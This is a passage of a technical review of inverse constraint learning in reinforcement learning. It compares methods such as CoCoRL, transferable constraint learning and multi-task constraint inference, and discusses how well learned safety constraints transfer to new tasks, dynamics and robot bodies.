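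Learning one penalty for several tasks can fail even if the learner knows each task's reward. Suppose one task gives a reward of 1 for either door, and another gives 0 for the left door and 1 for the right. An even split between the doors is optimal in the first task only if the penalty is the same for both doors. It is optimal in the second only if the penalty is larger by 1 for the right door, so no single penalty works for both tasks.

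These examples depend on soft constraints. Massiani and colleagues proved that, for a hard constraint in a deterministic system, a large enough penalty works for every bounded reward. An agent with a bonus for randomness also avoids the first problem, because it splits evenly between doors of equal value, but it still has the second. If it carries the equal penalties into the task that favours the right door, and the bonus has a weight of 1, it uses that door with probability $e/(1+e)$, or 73 per cent of the time.

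### New goals in a gridworld

Lindner and colleagues first experimented with 10×10 gridworlds that had 20 goal cells and 10 "limited" cells. The agent received a reward for reaching a goal, and four constraints capped how often it could visit limited cells. The researchers learned the constraints with 100 random seeds and tested them in three settings. The first kept everything the same, the second moved the goals, and the third changed the dynamics. In the third, the agent moved at random 20 per cent of the time during the demonstrations but always moved as intended in the test.

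They compared CoCoRL with three ways of learning rewards and with an idealised form of imitation:

| Baseline | Knows the demonstrators' rewards? | What it takes to the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Average IRL | No | The average of the rewards inferred for each demonstrator |
| Shared Reward IRL | No | A penalty common to all demonstrators, learned along with their separate rewards |
| Known Reward IRL | Yes | A common penalty, learned with the rewards given |
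| Imitation | No | The demonstrators' exact policies, from which it picks the best for the new reward |

CoCoRL was safe in all three settings, and its return approached that of the best safe policy as demonstrations accumulated. The reward learners came closest to safety when nothing changed, but still broke the constraints often. (An appendix adds that Average IRL and Shared Reward IRL did eventually become safe in that setting, at the price of a low return.)

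Imitation matched CoCoRL exactly, both in the original setting and with new goals. A linear reward always reaches its maximum over a convex hull at a corner, and each corner is a demonstrator's policy, so when the goals moved, CoCoRL only selected the demonstrated policy that best suited them. The learned constraint had an advantage only under new dynamics, where imitation became unsafe. Movement was now reliable, so the demonstrators' policies produced different totals, but the inequalities on those totals still applied.

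The experimental setup also put two of the reward baselines at a disadvantage. According to the appendix, the demonstrators in a gridworld share the same 20 goals and differ only slightly in what each goal is worth to them. Average IRL works only if the demonstrators' task rewards cancel out on average, and rewards for the same goals don't cancel. When the goals move, the averaged reward keeps rewarding the agent for visiting the old ones. Shared Reward IRL can fail in a similar way, because its learned penalty may include anything the demonstrators have in common. The failure of Known Reward IRL is better evidence, since it had more information than CoCoRL. But it reused its penalty at a fixed size, so we may learn little from this result about a penalty with a new multiplier.

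### Going straight after watching turns

The driving experiment is a harder test of transfer. In a two-dimensional simulator, a car approaches a four-way intersection and can turn left, turn right or go straight. The true constraints limit how often the car may speed, follow too closely, crash or leave the road, such as speeding in at most 20 per cent of steps and crashing in at most 5 per cent. Lindner and colleagues optimised synthetic drivers for different routes and driving styles under these limits. To test transfer to a new task, they learned constraints from drivers who only turned left or right, then rewarded the car for going straight. To test transfer to a new environment, they surrounded the car with defensive drivers during the demonstrations and aggressive ones afterwards.

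Across five seeds, CoCoRL kept within the limits in every setting, and with about 200 demonstrations it also earned high returns. Cars trained with inverse reinforcement learning earned decent returns and mostly avoided crashes, which also reduced their reward, but they ignored the speed limit and drove too close to others. Their violations became much more frequent when the reward changed, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size, as Lindner and colleagues suggest. Imitation did better than CoCoRL when nothing changed, but it did much worse at going straight, which no demonstrator had done, and was unsafe among aggressive drivers.

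CoCoRL avoids violations partly because the car sometimes stays still. The optimiser relies on random exploration to find a policy inside the hull, and when the hull is small it occasionally finds none. The car then waits in front of the intersection and earns a return of zero. Lindner and colleagues chart how often this happened but give no percentages. They confirmed that every policy the optimiser did find inside the hull was truly safe. In runs where the car only waits, though, the violation rate makes CoCoRL look better than it is, and the return is more informative.

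CoCoRL's success at going straight also depends on the choice of features. The simulator records nine: three for which exit the car took, two for its speed and heading, and four flags for speeding, following too closely, crashing and leaving the road. Lindner and colleagues built the hull from only the four flags, which are exactly the features that define the true constraints. They write that the method also works with all nine features but then needs more demonstrations and more diverse ones. In this test, more demonstrations of turning would not have been enough with all nine, because every driver who turns has a total of zero for "reached the exit straight ahead". Every mixture of those drivers also has zero, so a car that goes straight lies outside the hull. By using only the four flags, the experimenters supplied the knowledge that the choice of exit is irrelevant to safety, and CoCoRL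 only had to learn the limits on features already identified as relevant.

### Splitting a reward into a task and a constraint

CoCoRL never works out what the demonstrators wanted. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, take the opposite approach: they infer a complete reward and then split it. Their method, transferable constraint learning, assumes that the demonstrator's reward is a sum,

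$$r = r_p + r_c,$$

where $r_p$ pays for the task and the residual $r_c$ is a penalty for breaking the constraint.

Many splits give the same sum, so the method needs a way to choose one. The experimenter first lists features that have to do with the task, such as the distance to the goal, and $r_p$ may depend only on these. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the total reward $r$ and a policy $\pi$ that does well on it. Meanwhile the method looks for the $r_p$ whose own policy $\pi_p$ is as close as possible to $\pi$. It measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the states that $\pi$ visits:

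$$\min_{r_p}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{KL}\big(\pi_p(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big].$$

Whatever $r_p$ can't explain goes into $r_c$. In the kitchen, distance to the sink explains why people head there with their plates but not why they detour around the rug, so $r_c$ has to account for the detour. Solving this exactly would require a new policy for every candidate $r_p$, so Jang and colleagues instead compare estimates of long-run value under the two rewards.

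In the target setting, the experimenter writes a new task reward and treats $c = -r_c$ as a cost. The threshold $\alpha$ is the highest cost that the learned function gives to any state and action in the demonstrations, so everything the demonstrators did counts as allowed. The agent then solves

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_p^{\text{new}} - \lambda\,(c - \alpha)\big].$$

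Each task therefore has a new multiplier $\lambda$. This comes close to the experiment missing from the dispute between Hugessen et al. and Yue et al., since it learns a negative reward term by inverse reinforcement learning and reuses that term as a constraint.

### Trays, walls and a robot arm

Jang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in a two-dimensional physics simulator, with 32 demonstrations for each. In the first, a tray carries an object to a goal without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. In the second, an agent follows a wall while staying within a fixed range of distances from it. In the third, an agent wipes a curved surface while pressing hard enough. Jang and colleagues generated the demonstrations with policies they had trained under hand-written constraints. The tests used 100 new walls, 100 new surfaces and 6,000 tray environments with three types of object.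 The start and goal resembled those in the demonstrations in half of the tray environments and were random in the other half. The agent always had to reach a goal, so these tests varied the layout and the physics more than the kind of task.

Transferable constraint learning had the lowest violation rate in all three tasks and still reached the goal often, succeeding in up to 89.1 per cent of trials with the tray. The next best method was the constraint learner from Malik, Anwar and colleagues' *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Jang and colleagues report that the largest gap was 72 per cent, with new objects, but don't specify whether they mean percentage points. The Malik and Anwar method and two other baselines performed similarly to one another when starts and goals resembled the demonstrations, but their performance dropped sharply with new objects.

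A further test suggests why. Jang and colleagues measured how strongly each learned constraint correlated with the true task reward in 100 simple reaching environments. The correlation was close to zero for their own method and high for the baselines. The baselines' constraints had included part of the task, and that part could interfere in a new setting.

Several of the baselines were given the task reward, which was an advantage over transferable constraint learning, which was given only the features that reward could depend on. But the list of features is still a strong hint. In the tray task it contained only the positions of the tray and the goal, so anything related to tilt had to go into the residual. Lindner and colleagues told their learner which features mattered for safety, and Jang and colleagues told theirs which features mattered for the task, so neither experiment shows that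 a learner can separate the task from the constraints by itself. Jang and colleagues also compared their method only with other ways of learning constraints or corrections to a known reward, so they didn't test whether a complete scalar reward, learned for transfer, would have done as well.

For the physical tests, they used the Franka Emika Panda, an arm with seven joints. In the tray task, they trained a policy under the hand-written constraint for six hours, recorded 16 demonstrations of 30 steps each with a bar-shaped object, and then trained their method on the arm for two hours. With the learned constraint, the arm carried both the bar and a new T-shaped object without large tilts. For the wall task, they collected the demonstrations and trained the policy in simulation, and the arm then moved a ball along a new curved wall without hitting the wall or dropping the ball. They present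 both tests as successes but report neither the number of attempts nor a failure rate. The tray rig also had a motorised mechanism that put the object back whenever it fell, so training could be difficult on a robot without one.

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025), a later paper from the same laboratory, used the earlier method as a baseline on four tasks with rules about order or timing, such as "avoid blue regions until you reach a green one". In new environments, the earlier method broke the true rule in more than 85.9 per cent of episodes. These rules require memory of past steps, which the method's cost function lacks. The scoring was also stricter, since a single bad step made the whole episode a violation, whereas the 2023 experiments measured the share of bad steps.

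### Later tests in mazes and grids

Newer work has improved constraint inference more than it has extended the tests of transfer. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn from safe demonstrations and a known reward. They alter the demonstrator's actions slightly and use a learned model of the dynamics to predict the result. If an altered run would have earned more than the demonstration, the method infers that it must break a constraint. Their maze experiments separate the constraint from the demonstrator's policy. They turn each learned constraint into a map, let a shortest-path planner find routes to the goal from 20 starting points, and measure the share of time steps in forbidden areas:

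| Maze | Planner with the true constraint | Earlier method (ICSDICE) | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8% | 17.4% | 4.2% |
| Wide | 3.2% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| Disk | 0.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| Zigzag | 6.0% | 20.9% | 9.3% |

Even with the true constraint, there were some violations because the controller cut corners. The new method reduced violations by roughly 40 to 75 per cent compared with ICSDICE, which also had access to possibly unsafe runs. An imitation learner reached the goal from only 5 to 14 of the 20 starting points, depending on the maze. This is evidence that a learned constraint can be more reusable than a copied policy, although the goal and the obstacles did not move.

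*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) includes a change of goal. A robot learned from controller-generated demonstrations to avoid four cups, then avoided them while moving from new starting points to new goals. The evidence is qualitative, and the new task was close to the original.

In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) infer constraints from demonstrators with unknown and conflicting preferences. Their method sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups, infers a reward for each group, and looks for constraints that help explain all the groups at once. In small gridworlds, one simulated expert preferred grass and another preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. Over 50 seeds, the method found 95.5 per cent of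 the forbidden cells on average, and 86.9 per cent of the cells it marked as forbidden really were. A version that assumed a single shared preference did almost as well, with 93.5 and 85.7 per cent. Both experts had the same start and goal, so the two preferences may have added little information about the constraint. The cells wrongly marked as forbidden were ones that neither expert had visited. Shah and colleagues did not test the inferred constraints on a new task, but a new goal could easily require a route through such cells.

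### Demonstrations from people

In all of these experiments, the demonstrations came from a trained agent or a controller rather than a person. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) explains that this is common because nobody knows the exact constraints that human drivers obey, so an experimenter can't check a learned constraint against them. Its highway tests used environments taken from recordings of real traffic, but the demonstrations came from agents trained to obey speed and distance limits that the researchers had added. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes its highway data as human driver trajectories but prepares the dataset the same way as this benchmark, so its results are not clear evidence about learning from people either.

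*DRIVE* (2025) uses learned constraints to plan trajectories on real-world driving datasets, with objectives such as safety, efficiency and comfort. It reports better constraint satisfaction and generalisation. However, the true rule behind recorded driving is unknown, so experimenters must measure constraint satisfaction against a substitute, and the score is only as reliable as that substitute.

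The evidence from physical robots is stronger for a different kind of constraint. In *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), a robot learns tasks such as opening locks and drawers from one demonstration, some exploration of its own and a few targeted human corrections. It succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time across seven real-world tasks. The method represents the demonstration as a sequence of contacts with the environment, which carries over to new positions and shapes. These contacts constrain the robot in ways that help it, as when a keyhole guides a key into place. The results don't show that a robot can learn from people a rule that forbids something it would otherwise gain from doing, such as walking on a rug.

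One way to test that would be to have volunteers carry out several household tasks while following a rule that is hidden from the learner. The demonstrations would include human hesitations and mistakes, but the experimenter would know the rule and could score how well the robot followed it on a task that none of the volunteers had performed.

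## Why do constraints learned from one task forbid too much?

When all the demonstrations come from one task, a learner can explain them perfectly by forbidding everything the demonstrators did not do. The resulting constraint is safe, but it is useless for any task that requires a different route.

### One path through a grid

Suppose the kitchen floor is a grid of three rows and five columns. Each move goes one cell up, down, left or right and costs 1. A rug covers C3, and a person walks around it from C1 to C5. Dashes mark the cells that the person never entered:

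| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | – | – | – | – |
| B | – | path | path | path | – |
| C | start | path | rug | path | goal |

Scobee and Sastry assume that people choose paths somewhat randomly but favour those with a high total reward $R$. If $C$ is the set of forbidden cells, the probability of a permitted path $\xi$ is

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi' \text{ permitted by } C} e^{R(\xi')}.$$

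As long as $C$ permits the demonstration, the numerator stays the same. Forbidding another cell can only remove terms from $Z$, so it never makes the demonstration less probable. Counting only paths of up to six moves that never revisit a cell, the numbers are:

| Forbidden cells | Paths left | Probability of the demonstrated path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 6% |
| C3 | 4 | 25% |
| C3, B1 | 2 | 50% |
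| C3, B1, B5 | 1 | 100% |

The first step correctly forbids the rug. The next two forbid floor that should be allowed, yet together they improve the fit by almost as large a factor. Forbidding row A as well changes nothing here because no path this short reaches it, but it would improve the fit a little if longer paths counted. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the learner may forbid any set of state-action pairs, the best-scoring constraint forbids every pair missing from the demonstrations.

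If the owner then sends the robot to A5, the learned constraint forbids the goal itself, even though it is only six moves away and the rug is easy to avoid. More demonstrations of the original task would remove B1 and B5 from the constraint, because they lie on equally short detours, but probably not row A.

Other learning methods have the same tendency. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, alternate two steps. They find the best policy under the current constraint and add it to a collection, then raise the cost of the policies in the collection as far as the demonstrator's own threshold allows. They prove that the policies converge to the demonstrator's, and explain that this happens because all other policies eventually become infeasible. (Their practical algorithm simplifies the second step and gives up the proof.)

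This kind of overfitting is hard to detect in the source setting. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, three of four methods learned policies that closely matched the demonstrator's on 7×7 grids, but most of the learned constraints covered more cells than the true ones.

### Several tasks, one constraint

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses demonstrations of several tasks to narrow the constraint. The example is a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The tasks have different rewards, which the learner knows, but share dynamics and an unknown constraint.

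The method is a game between a constraint player, which chooses one cost function $c$, and $K$ policy players, one for each task. With $\pi_E^i$ for the demonstrator's policy on task $i$, the objective is

$$\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K}\ \max_{\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^K \ge 0}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big[ J_{r^i-\lambda^i c}(\pi_E^i) - J_{r^i-\lambda^i c}(\pi^i) \Big].$$

Each round has two steps:

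1. For every task, a constrained reinforcement learning algorithm finds the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its total cost at or below zero. Each task has its own multiplier $\lambda^i$.
2. The constraint player picks the cost function that makes these policies, and those from earlier rounds, look as costly as possible compared with the demonstrators. A regularisation term keeps the cost function from changing too abruptly.

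Costs range from −1 to 1, and the search considers only cost functions that give every demonstrator a total cost of at most zero. In the experiments, the cost function is a neural network trained to output 1 for states that the learned policies visit and −1 for states that the demonstrators visit.

With one task, the constraint player can forbid every unvisited state without penalty. This is especially likely when the policy player gets a bonus for randomness, because it then tries every state it can reach. With more tasks, such a broad constraint incurs a penalty. If the person in the grid also walks from C1 to A5 through B1 and row A, the number of unvisited cells falls from eight to two, B5 and the rug. A third trip, from C5 straight up to A5, leaves only the rug.

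Lindner and colleagues proved that a single reward cannot always explain several constrained demonstrators, but Kim and colleagues note that the proof doesn't apply when each task can scale the constraint by its own multiplier.

### How many tasks are enough?

To identify the constraint exactly, Kim and colleagues require as many different demonstrators as there are state-action pairs, $|S||A|$. Each must be optimal and reach the constraint's limit, and none may behave like a mixture of the others. A demonstrator's visiting frequencies are a point in a space with $|S||A|$ dimensions, and it takes that many points to fix the plane that represents the constraint. Even the 15-cell grid with four actions would need 60 demonstrators.

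The second answer asks only that the constraint work well on average. Suppose tasks come independently from one distribution, each run lasts $T$ steps, and the learner chooses from a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ of cost functions that contains the true one. The number of tasks must be at least on the order of

$$K \gtrsim \frac{(2T)^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}.$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, one of the learned constraints leads to policies that on average earn at most $2\varepsilon T$ less reward than the demonstrators. The policies' true cost exceeds the demonstrators' by at most $3\varepsilon T$, plus an error that shrinks as the game runs for more rounds. The demonstrators needn't be optimal, but they must be safe on average.

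This guarantee covers new tasks only if they come from the same distribution. With the constants in the proof, it also requires about 21 million tasks for 1,000 candidate cost functions, $T = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 95 per cent confidence. Measuring the error per step would remove the factor of $T^2$, but the guarantee would still require about 2,000 tasks.

### Ten routes through a maze

The experiments use a simulated four-legged ant robot. In two single-task tests, Kim and colleagues limited either the robot's speed or its position and learned the limit from 20 demonstrations. They specified in advance that the constraint was a linear function of speed or of position. The error in the learned speed limit fell from 0.249 after one round to 0.006 after ten, and the error in the position limit fell from 0.052 to 0.000. So a single task can be enough if the designer already knows the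 form of the constraint. An earlier method by Glen Chou and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues adapted to these tasks, had errors of 0.246 for speed and 0.311 for position.

In the multi-task test, the ant was in a maze with walls that it could pass through at a cost of 1 per step. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal in the rightmost column and two possible starting points on the left. The constraint was now a deep network with no prescribed form.

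A network trained on one task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training one network on all ten together roughly recovered the true maze, and the policies matched the demonstrators' reward and constraint violations after one round. Training ten separate networks and taking the average or maximum of their outputs did not help. Each network marks places that only the other demonstrators visited as likely forbidden, so the maximum combines their mistakes, and the average can still forbid a corridor that only one demonstrator used.

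This supports the explanation of why varied tasks help, but Kim and colleagues compared only one task with ten, so the results don't show how quickly the false walls disappear as tasks are added. They also tested the policies on the same ten tasks that supplied the demonstrations. Learning from nine tasks and trying the tenth would have tested transfer directly.

Extra tasks won't necessarily correct a habit that all the demonstrators share. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, build on the multi-task method and warn that demonstrations must cover enough of the space outside the true constraint. If the demonstrator departs from the expected route for some reason other than safety, the learner can mistake the avoided states for forbidden ones. (Some apparent excess is legitimate, since an ideal learner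 also forbids states from which failure has become unavoidable.)

### Preferring the smallest constraint

Scobee and Sastry's remedy needs only one task. Their algorithm starts with nothing forbidden, then forbids one state, action or feature at a time, choosing the one that rules out undemonstrated paths with the highest total probability. It stops when the next constraint would improve the fit to the demonstrations, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, by less than a threshold.

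In the kitchen grid, the algorithm forbids the rug first, because 77 per cent of the probability lies on paths that cross it. Forbidding it improves the fit by 1.47. With a single demonstration, forbidding B1 and then B5 improves the fit by 0.69 each time, so the algorithm would wrongly forbid both at the threshold of 0.1 from Scobee and Sastry's experiments. Row A stays open because forbidding it would not improve the fit, and the robot can still reach A5. If the demonstrations are spread evenly over the four short detours, the algorithm stops after forbidding the rug.

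In their own experiments on a 9×9 grid, false constraints also became rarer with more demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the fit was excellent but many of the constraints were false.

They also used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, one of the few tests with human demonstrators. They learned the reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle, but missed some of its cells and wrongly forbade three cells outside it. A lower threshold would have caught more of the obstacle, but might have added more false constraints. They did not test the learned constraint on a new route.

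This remedy assumes that the true rule can be expressed with few constraints in the learner's vocabulary. A ban on all rugs is one constraint if *rug* is a feature, but it may take dozens if the learner has only floor cells. For continuous states, Liu and colleagues' survey describes a similar approach, which adds a penalty on the total size of the cost function. Two of the methods in the 7×7 benchmark included such a penalty, but the benchmark paper reports that it had limited impact.

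### Choosing where the next demonstration goes

A learner that can request demonstrations doesn't have to wait for varied tasks. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), the learner chooses the start and goal of each new demonstration. It represents the constraint with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every point. It fits this model to the places where earlier demonstrations reached the constraint's boundary.

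The algorithm draws several plausible constraints from the model and finds the most uncertain point on the boundary of each. It then looks for a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that the shortest safe path between them should bend tightly around the boundary. A demonstrator supplies the path, the algorithm updates the model, and the process repeats.

The comparison was with start and goal states picked at random. Qiu and colleagues sampled thousands of points and measured how often each method correctly labelled them as safe or unsafe:

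| Simulated robot and obstacle | Chosen starts and goals | Random starts and goals |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first obstacle | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Unicycle, second obstacle | 100% | 99.12% |
| Unicycle, third obstacle | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass obstacle | 99.19% | 94.23% |

Most of the improvement was near the edges of obstacles. Qiu and colleagues also report better results on a seven-joint arm, in simulation and on hardware, but give no accuracy figures because the space was too large to sample properly. They don't test unseen tasks, although an accurate map of the whole space should help with any new goal in it.

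The method assumes known dynamics, a known quantity that the demonstrator minimises (here, roughly path length) and a demonstrator who produces locally optimal paths on request. The learner may also request unsafe demonstrations. In these experiments, it accepted some start or goal states with an estimated safety probability of only 55 per cent, and others at 30 per cent. This is harmless in simulation, but a human demonstrator would need to be able to refuse such requests.

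### Altered runs in place of unsafe data

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a way to get evidence about forbidden behaviour without new demonstrations. Their method simulates altered versions of a demonstration and treats them as forbidden if they would have earned more reward than the original. Each altered run lasts 24 steps, and its score includes an estimate of the reward after the last step. The inference is sound if the demonstrator was optimal and the predictions are exact.

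This gives the learner a reason to forbid a state other than that nobody went there. But the argument doesn't show which step broke the constraint, and the method raises the average cost of the whole run. To counterbalance this, a second part of the training uses the demonstrations to penalise constraints that forbid demonstrated states or don't fit the mathematical conditions for the demonstrator's path to be optimal.

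Zhang and colleagues tested each part separately on five simulated robot tasks. They measured how much of a mixed set of safe and unsafe behaviour each learned constraint allowed:

| Task | Truly safe | Altered runs only | Optimality conditions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, body speed | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Ant, joint speed | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
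| Half-cheetah | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

With altered runs alone, the constraint forbade everything. It still ranked states well from safer to less safe, but its cut-off was in the wrong place. The half-cheetah trained with it had no violations and a return of −3. With both parts, the return rose to 2,338 and there were 54 violations per 1,000 steps.

Even the full method allowed less than it should have on all five tasks. For the hopper, 45 of every 100 transitions were safe but the method allowed only 24, so it must have rejected at least 47 per cent of the safe ones. It reduced violations by 35 to 97 per cent compared with the earlier method ICSDICE, but its return was lower on three of the five tasks. The policies in this comparison were also trained on a second dataset that included unsafe behaviour, so only the constraints were learned without unsafe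 data.

Besides near-optimal demonstrators, the method also needs a known, differentiable reward, meaning one whose slope can be computed at every state and action. The robot tests kept the same reward, and the maze tests changed only the starting point, so neither tested transfer to a new goal. Altered runs also stay fairly close to the demonstrations, where the learned dynamics are most reliable, but a new goal may be much further away.

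Researchers are still studying how to balance caution against reward. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, use an objective that weighs conservative behaviour against high-reward paths that may include unsafe steps.

### Places that no task gives a reason to visit

None of these remedies shows whether the second rug, the one under the kitchen window, is forbidden. People had no reason to cross it, so an optimal demonstrator would behave the same way whether or not crossing it was allowed, and more safe demonstrations would not reveal which rule is correct.

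The learner needs a default for behaviour that its demonstrations don't cover. CoCoRL, the method from Lindner and colleagues, rejects behaviour outside the range of its demonstrations. Kim and colleagues object that this could make it perform very poorly on a new task. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm allows behaviour unless the demonstrations give evidence against it, so it risks allowing too much. In their 9×9 grid, the algorithm missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was in the bottom-right corner and nobody would have made that move anyway.

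Kim and colleagues' guarantee avoids the problem by assuming that future tasks resemble past ones, so the robot will rarely have a reason to cross the second rug. That assumption fails when the owner asks the robot to water the plants on the windowsill. The learner could request a demonstration that ends on the rug, and if the person steps onto it, the rug is allowed. A refusal would also be informative, but Qiu and colleagues' method can't use it because it learns only from completed paths.

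## Do learned constraints hold under different dynamics or in a different body?

A constraint learned from one task can forbid routes that the task happened not to need. Similarly, a constraint learned from one robot can forbid actions that were dangerous only for that robot. For example, a heavy robot with weak brakes has to slow down well before it reaches the rug. A learner that watches it may conclude that no robot should approach the rug at walking pace, and then impose this limit on a light robot that could easily stop in time.

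### One wall and three robots

The best-known evidence for transfer between bodies comes from Anwar and colleagues. They started with a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, which earned reward for moving away from its starting point in any direction. Moving backwards is easier for it, so they forbade all positions with $x < -3$, which amounts to a wall behind the robot. They trained a network on 45 demonstration runs to tell permitted from forbidden behaviour.

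They then gave the network to two other robots and trained each to maximise its own reward under the learned constraint. One was an Ant with two legs disabled. The other was the Point, a much simpler robot rewarded for circling the origin at a distance of 10 units, so the wall cut across its route. Over five random seeds, both robots performed as well as an expert.

The two baselines kept the new robots safe but restricted them too much. One was a classifier trained once to separate the demonstrations from an unconstrained agent's runs. The other was the modified version of GAIL, which learns a reward correction. With either baseline, the robots earned less reward than an agent that had no information about the wall, even though that agent's score was already low because crossing the wall ended the episode.

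The GAIL variant had done as well as the constraint learner on the original Ant, so its performance there did not predict its poor transfer. According to Anwar and colleagues' description, they also reused its learned function as a constraint, with a new multiplier for each robot. This is close to the test missing from the dispute between Hugessen and colleagues and Yue and colleagues, and the reused correction did badly. But the result covers only one method and one rule, and the constraint learner had an extra term that encouraged it to forbid as little as possible.

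A footnote in the paper makes the Point result less surprising. The Ant's state has 113 numbers, most of which describe its own joints and mean nothing for the Point, so Anwar and colleagues repeated the learning with a network that saw only the $x$ and $y$ coordinates. The true rule is a limit on $x$, and $x$ means the same thing for every robot. The test therefore shows that a rule about position can transfer between robots if the experimenters first limit the learner's input to position.

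The broken Ant has the same state variables as the intact one, so its constraint could presumably use all of them. The broken Ant is therefore the better test of whether a learned function depends on the body, though the two bodies are very similar.

### Where failure has happened and where it is certain

Suppose a robot is driving straight at the rug at 1 metre per second, through a passage too narrow to turn in. Its brakes can slow it by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs half a metre to stop. If it is 0.3 metres from the rug, it has not broken the rule yet, but it can no longer avoid breaking it.

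The failure set $\mathcal{F}$ contains only the states with the robot on the rug. The backward reachable tube, $\mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal{F})$, also includes the states from which the robot can no longer avoid the rug. The failure set depends only on the rule, but the tube also depends on the dynamics. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the robot needs one metre to stop, so the tube grows.

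Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that an ideal constraint learner recovers the tube. Their first step, Lemma 4.1, compares two demonstrators with the same objective. One must stay out of the failure set and the other must stay out of the whole tube. The lemma states that they have the same best policies:

$$\arg\max_{\pi \text{ avoids } \mathcal{F}} P(\pi) \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi \text{ avoids } \mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal{F})} P(\pi),$$

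where $P$ is any measure of performance. Anyone who enters the tube ends up in the failure set, so a demonstrator who avoids the failure set must also avoid the tube. The failure set lies inside the tube, so the reverse holds as well. Safe demonstrations therefore cannot show which of the two rules the demonstrator had in mind. (If there are disturbances such as wind, the tube is defined by the worst case. The argument then needs a demonstrator who stays safe in the worst case, and not just in typical weather.)

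Theorem 4.2 says which of the two a particular learner will choose. The learner starts with no constraint and gets a bonus for randomness, so it visits every state with some probability. A classifier then compares its visits with the demonstrator's. With $\rho_L(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ for how often the learner and the demonstrator visit a state, the best classifier is

$$\hat c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_L(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.$$

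The demonstrator never enters the tube, so $\rho_E$ is zero there and $\hat c$ is infinite. If the demonstrator visits every state outside the tube, $\hat c$ is finite at those states, so the tube is exactly the set of states with infinite cost.

At best, this kind of learner recovers the tube. No real demonstrator visits every safe state, so a learner trained on too few tasks also prohibits some safe states outside the tube.

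Qadri and colleagues compare the result to learning a value function instead of the intended reward. A value function already accounts for what the dynamics allow, which makes it easier to find a good policy in the same environment but harder to reuse the function elsewhere. By this argument, a learned constraint may lack the independence from dynamics that was meant to make it transferable.

### An agile car and a sluggish one

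Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on a Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle whose state is its position and heading. The car had to drive between various starts and goals without hitting a circular obstacle of radius 1. It moved forward at 0.6 units per second by default, and its controls could turn it and change its speed. Wind could push it at up to 0.6 units per second along each axis.

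| | Change in speed | Speed range | Turning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agile car | up to ±1.5 | −0.9 to 2.1 | up to ±1.5 |
| Sluggish car | up to ±0.7 | −0.1 to 1.3 | up to ±0.7 |

These numbers explain why the tubes differ. When the agile car faces the obstacle, it can reverse at 0.9, faster than the wind can push it forward. The sluggish car can reverse at only 0.1, so in a region in front of the obstacle, a strong enough wind will carry it into a collision before it can turn away.

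For each car, Qadri and colleagues trained expert policies on about 200 tasks and ran the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues on the demonstrations. They computed the true tubes separately with a standard numerical solver. The agile car's tube was close to the obstacle itself, while the sluggish car's was visibly larger. The constraint learned for each car resembled its true tube. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to areas that the demonstrations covered poorly.

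The evidence for this match is mostly visual. The paper also plots accuracy, precision and recall over three seeds, but according to the caption, these scores compare the learned set with the true failure set. They therefore don't measure how closely the learned set matches the tube when the tube and the failure set differ.

The agile car helps explain why earlier work could overlook the problem. If a robot can stop or turn almost instantly, its tube and its failure set are nearly the same, so the learned constraint looks like the rule the experimenter wrote down. Qadri and colleagues note that such robots are common in this literature.

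### From agile to sluggish, and back

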